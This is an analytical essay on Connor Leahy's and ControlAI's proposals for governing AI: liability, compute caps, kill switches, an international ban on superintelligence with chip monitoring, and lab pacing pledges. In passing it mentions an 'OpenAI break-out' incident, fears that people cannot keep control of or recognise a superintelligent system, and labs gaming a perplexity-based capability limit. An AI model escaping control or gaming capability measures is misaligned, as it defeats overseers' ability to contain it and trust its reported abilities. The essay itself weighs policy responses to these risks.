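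Plain ignorance also poorly explains what politicians have said and done. Ed Husic, Australia's former industry minister, had planned mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. He told ABC News (2026) why his government shelved them: "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump". *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted AI labs to take responsibility for their risks and would propose an incident warning system with China. A US task force then commissioned a report on AI risks, including whether people can keep control of the models.

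These officials have heard the warning. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains their reluctance more simply, arguing that the US administration treats its lead in technology as a matter of national security and so can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous. If superintelligence is an adversary, opposing a slowdown is a terrible mistake, but national rivalry could lead to it without help from lobbyists. Leahy seems to have more hope for governments than the word "uninformed" suggests. According to Ashby, he thinks that they are more likely than technology companies to understand the threat, and that military veterans "get it" at once.

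### Slow institutions

Leahy also thinks that technology has advanced faster than the institutions that should oversee it. On Modern CTO, his complaint about companies without democratic oversight covered political speech and AI as well as dating apps. He called AI a "blitzkrieg" that had very quickly destroyed copyright, privacy and many people's work. The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that institutions work badly, but on Boeree's podcast Win-Win he treated their rigidity as the larger problem. Someone who agrees with Cowen might worry that a sweeping prohibition would add to that rigidity, because it would be hard to undo if the fears behind it turned out wrong and wouldn't help governments respond faster to whatever came next.

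In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also call for institutional reform, without assuming superintelligence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They describe society's resilience, its capacity to absorb shocks and recover, as the most neglected defence. The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet* is similarly practical. It treats slowing AI as unrealistic and recommends building the capacity to detect and report AI misbehaviour.

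The disagreement with Leahy is largely about speed. He told The Great Simplification that AI research is software work, so an AI as good as the best scientists, running a thousand times faster, could do more than two years of research in a day. At that speed, no institution could adapt in time, and stopping would be the only sane response. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, institutions have time to adapt, and resilience is more valuable than a halt.

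### Is "sanity" a diagnosis?

This makes "sanity" an awkward word. In the 2023 essay, a saner world is one that has already stopped building AGI. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau use the phrase in much the same way in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, writing that a saner world would coordinate not to build such systems until people know how to do so safely. If the test of a society's sanity is whether it reaches that conclusion, Kapoor and his co-authors fail by definition, however carefully they reason.

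Critics of the whole debate can also say that the public is focusing on the wrong things. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Calling one of these concerns sane doesn't show that it is the right one to focus on.

The idea can be tested if it refers to how people reach and share their conclusions. Researchers could compare what lab staff say about the risk in anonymous surveys with what they say under their own names. If Leahy and Alfour's charge is right, the gap should be large. ControlAI could also give detailed briefings to a random selection of legislators and see whether they come to support a ban more often than the rest. If the briefed legislators understood the argument and still declined, the problem would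 be disagreement, which better information wouldn't fix.

People could also check whether institutions keep to their own rules. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for ControlAI, Bilge (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges when a model has become dangerous. The company had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most serious rating, in one of its models. People could call that a failure even if they think superintelligence is a century away.

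## From diagnosis to policy: liability, compute limits and a ban on superintelligence

A company can drop a safety rule that it wrote for itself. Leahy's policy proposals would instead give courts and governments control over such rules. Since 2023 his proposals have grown from limits on how companies train and run AI to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and he has changed his mind about some details.

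### Four proposals from 2023

Leahy presented an early set of policy proposals in remarks to Britain's House of Lords in 2023. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a later summary of his public statements, he wanted both users and developers of an AI system to be liable for damage it caused. He also proposed a cap on the computing power used in a training run, a tested ability to halt powerful systems already in use, and a moratorium on systems trained with unprecedented amounts of computing power.

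Liability changes the payoffs. If a court made each of Alexander's fish farmers compensate his neighbours for his pollution, a farmer who switched off his filter would save $300 but owe $1,000, so he would keep it running without a king or pact to make him. Leahy's example was voice cloning, where developers who had to pay part of the damages from misuse would have a reason to make misuse harder.

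But a company can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $100 billion, however bad the catastrophe is, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore much better suited to the harms AI already causes than to extinction, the harm Leahy fears most.

He has since turned against half of this proposal. In December 2025 he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies try to blame users for misuse at every opportunity. He said he "would push against user liability" because the law should put responsibility on the party best placed to prevent the harm, which is the company.

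The cap on computing power does not make racing less attractive, but it gives a regulator a definite limit to enforce, since engineers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. It can also build trust, because rivals can check one another. According to an advisory brief published by the United Nations (2025), the computing power used to train the most advanced AI has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Training on that scale takes large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Leahy's moratorium was also a cap on computing power, set at the size of the largest systems already trained. ControlAI's early proposals to British lawmakers were milder and included a licence for training any model with more than 10^25 operations.

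A tested ability to halt AI systems is purely an enforcement tool. Leahy illustrated the need for testing by telling the Canadian committee that he had once asked someone at a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers. The person said no, because nobody there knew where all of them were. Leahy saw a lot of value in "stop buttons" but warned against relying on them, since people might not recognize the first superintelligent system until it was too late.

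Legislators have taken up the idea, though there is no evidence that they got it from Leahy. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill from a Democrat and a Republican that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require the companies to build the means to do so. In Britain, the proposer of a similar amendment to a cybersecurity bill argued for it on PoliticsHome, citing the OpenAI break-out.

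### The testimony in Canada

By the time he spoke to the Canadian committee, on 1 December 2025, Leahy was asking for a ban. The transcript from the House of Commons of Canada (2025) records three recommendations:

- The government should "publicly recognize superintelligence as a national and global security threat" that could cause human extinction.
- It should begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The agreement should also restrict and monitor precursors, such as AI systems that improve themselves.
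- It should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil.

Michael Barrett, a Conservative member, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of such a treaty. Gabriel Alfour, who was testifying alongside Leahy, answered that once anyone builds superintelligence, everyone loses, including the country that built it. Before that point, he said, "there is an actual race", because countries gain a lot from stronger systems that they can still steer (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*).

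This division shapes the whole programme. If superintelligence is an adversary to whoever builds it, a country gives up nothing by banning it at home and need not wait for others. But the precursors, such as data centres and AI systems that can hack, are useful in themselves. A country that restricts them on its own falls behind, so the prisoner's dilemma still applies. Alfour told the committee that no country should be disadvantaged by such limits while others moved ahead.

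If, as Leahy says, people can't recognize a superintelligence in time, a ban on superintelligence alone can't be enforced when it matters. The ban has to restrict the precursors, and countries have a reason to cheat on those restrictions. Alfour called the precursors a moving target, and Leahy described the task as "tractable but hard".

### A ban that waits for enough members

In 2026 some campaigners wanted the United States to stop building data centres. Leahy and Alfour opposed this in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They argued that companies would move abroad or put the money into better algorithms, and that the country would in effect disarm alone. They were just as opposed to deregulation. Leahy still wanted to limit computing power, as he had in 2023, but now only if rivals accepted the same limits.

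Their alternative is an international agreement that takes effect only when "a critical mass of actors" has joined. This is the binding agreement from the two-lab game, with countries in place of labs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good precedent, and Leahy praised it in Canada. It could come into force only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. But giving up those chemicals was easier than giving up a lead in AI would be, because industry could develop substitutes.

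Leahy and Alfour propose escalating penalties for countries that break the agreement. A country that builds data centres above a certain size might face export controls. One that automates too much of its economy or lets general-purpose AI into its military chain of command might face sanctions, tariffs or embargoes. They also say that countries have a "legitimate right to self-defense" against any state that pursues superintelligence, which seems to allow military force. They give no figures for the limits on data centre size or automation, and negotiators would probably spend years settling them.

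Other people have worked on the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the number of operations in a training run and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the members would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what people used them for.

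The less often inspectors catch cheating, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the two-lab game, a penalty that was certain to be imposed only had to exceed 2 points. With a 50% chance of detection it has to exceed 4, and with a 10% chance it has to exceed 20.

### Why ControlAI talks to legislators

No government will negotiate such a treaty if its members have never heard of the problem. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, thinks most of them haven't. Alfour (2026) complains in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that other organizations worry about seeming respectable, as if they had to overcome resistance, when the people they want to reach lack the information.

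ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked each of them to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the signatures were meant to create common knowledge, because signing shows a legislator's colleagues that the legislator understands the risk, while agreeing privately in a meeting does not. Of the first 140 briefings, 126 were for parliamentarians and 14 for their staff. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

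The organization also helps citizens write to their representatives. Letters can change a legislator's incentives, since they suggest that supporting the issue could win votes and make it less risky to be among the first to sign. ControlAI credits its parliamentary support partly to the thousands of messages lawmakers have received.

*Superintelligent AI* reports that by August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and that its campaign had the support of more than 125 in Britain and more than 30 in Canada. Fortune (2026) gave the same British figure on 30 July. The British figure is high for a campaign less than two years old, but it is under a tenth of Parliament, which has 650 members in the Commons and roughly 800 in the Lords. Not all the signatories have endorsed a ban. Fortune describes the demand as formal recognition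 of superintelligence as a security threat, which is the first and least demanding of the three things Leahy asked of Canada.

The campaign has at least got the question raised in parliament. On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government turned him down. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported the minister's view that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI, an answer that every country in a race could give.

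### If a country cheats

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, objected in the same debate that nobody could enforce a moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). ControlAI replies that advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, points out that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and mostly to designs from Nvidia in the United States. Miotti adds that large data centres are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

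This is a strong reply for the next few years. It shows that a large secret project would be hard to hide and that treaty members could cut off its supplies. It is less reassuring about a country that openly leaves the treaty with a large stock of chips already in its data centres, as both China and the United States have.

Even when a site is visible, inspectors may find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, as Scher (2025) admits in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which proposes a treaty of this kind. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or an experiment in self-improving AI.

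*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes dealing with defection through deterrence instead of a treaty. States would spy on rival AI projects and disrupt any that became too threatening. This requires no trust, but states would still need to see what their rivals were doing, and a mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could start the kind of conflict the policy was meant to prevent. Leahy and Alfour's right to self-defence carries the same danger, though under a treaty inspectors would have a chance to correct the mistake before an attack.

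### Cheaper computing

The objection that monitoring will eventually fail is harder to answer, and ControlAI largely concedes it. Miotti writes that within a few years, the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor, perhaps small enough for terrorists to obtain.

Leahy and Alfour write that training GPT-2 may have cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost has fallen nearly 600-fold, or by a factor of about two and a half each year. If a treaty capped training at a hundredth of the computing power that superintelligence would take today, and that requirement fell at the same rate, the cap would no longer prevent superintelligence after about five years. The true rate for a cap may well be slower, because GPT-2 is a small, old model and part of the saving comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the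 number of operations. But cheaper chips still help anyone trying to cheat, because they make a secret project easier to hide.

Leahy and Alfour use this figure to show that a ban on new data centres would fail. It also weakens their own plan to the extent that the plan relies on monitoring chips and data centres, so they want to restrict other precursors too. Alfour told the Canadian committee that governments should, for now, stop research programmes that aim at superintelligence and limit the release of open models, since nobody can recall a model after its release. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check what a few researchers are working out on a whiteboard. A ban of this kind would delay superintelligence, but by less the longer governments wait to start, which is why ControlAI is in a hurry.

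### Who enforces the ban?

An authority that could find every hidden data centre and force a nuclear-armed state to close one would itself be enormously powerful. Some critics think it would amount to a world government and would have to become more intrusive as data centres got smaller.

Aguirre (2025) disagrees in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants a hard cap on the computing power used to train a neural network and a limit on how fast a finished system can run. *Keep the Future Human* argues that governments could impose both without invading people's privacy because the supply chain for chips is so narrow.

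He is probably right as long as the chips stay scarce. If dangerous AI could one day run on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to check those too, and penalties would have to be harsher because detection would be unreliable. The worry about concentrated power therefore grows as computing gets cheaper. A treaty could also be unfair well before that point. The few countries that control the supply of chips could deny them to everyone else, and somebody would have to decide whether a country had automated "too much" of its economy.

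Some plans for a halt would let a single international laboratory continue above the compute limit. Leahy's exempts nobody, which avoids one kind of concentration of power and fits what he told Hagens about trusting no person or group with that much power. Critics who fear a strong enforcer also need to compare it with the alternative, in which a few companies build something that would give them more power than any inspector if they managed to control it.

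### November 2026

At the end of November 2026, one leading company tried restraint on its own and another proposed joint restraint. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and would continue its smaller-scale research.

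The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). It estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or eight to twelve hours for each week Anthropic waited. The estimate comes from a model rather than observation, and it doesn't measure whether the weeks made one system safer, which Amodei could fairly say was their purpose. Still, two to three days is a small gain if the aim is to slow the race, and it supports Leahy's view that companies can't stop the race one at a time. Amodei slowed down and kept his job, which supports Leahy's other view, that a chief executive can do something.

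On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the limits would move over time, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each lab is willing to hold back as long as the others do, it helps that they said this publicly.

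The agreement is far from what Leahy has asked for. A lab could still go on to build superintelligence once it had shown its safeguards, and in 2023 he and Alfour attacked responsible scaling policies for working in much the same way. The agreement would also have no outside enforcer, so it would be as fragile as Steve's pact on the lake, and any lab that stayed out could do what Mike did. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign and says that superintelligence "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations".

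The choice of measure is also disputed. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a lab could stay under the limit while its systems grew more dangerous, and its rivals would have little reason to trust its figures. A government could require a better test and punish anyone who cheated on it. Brockman has helped finance a campaign against AI regulation, so whether he supports a law making these limits binding will be better evidence of his intentions than the proposal itself.
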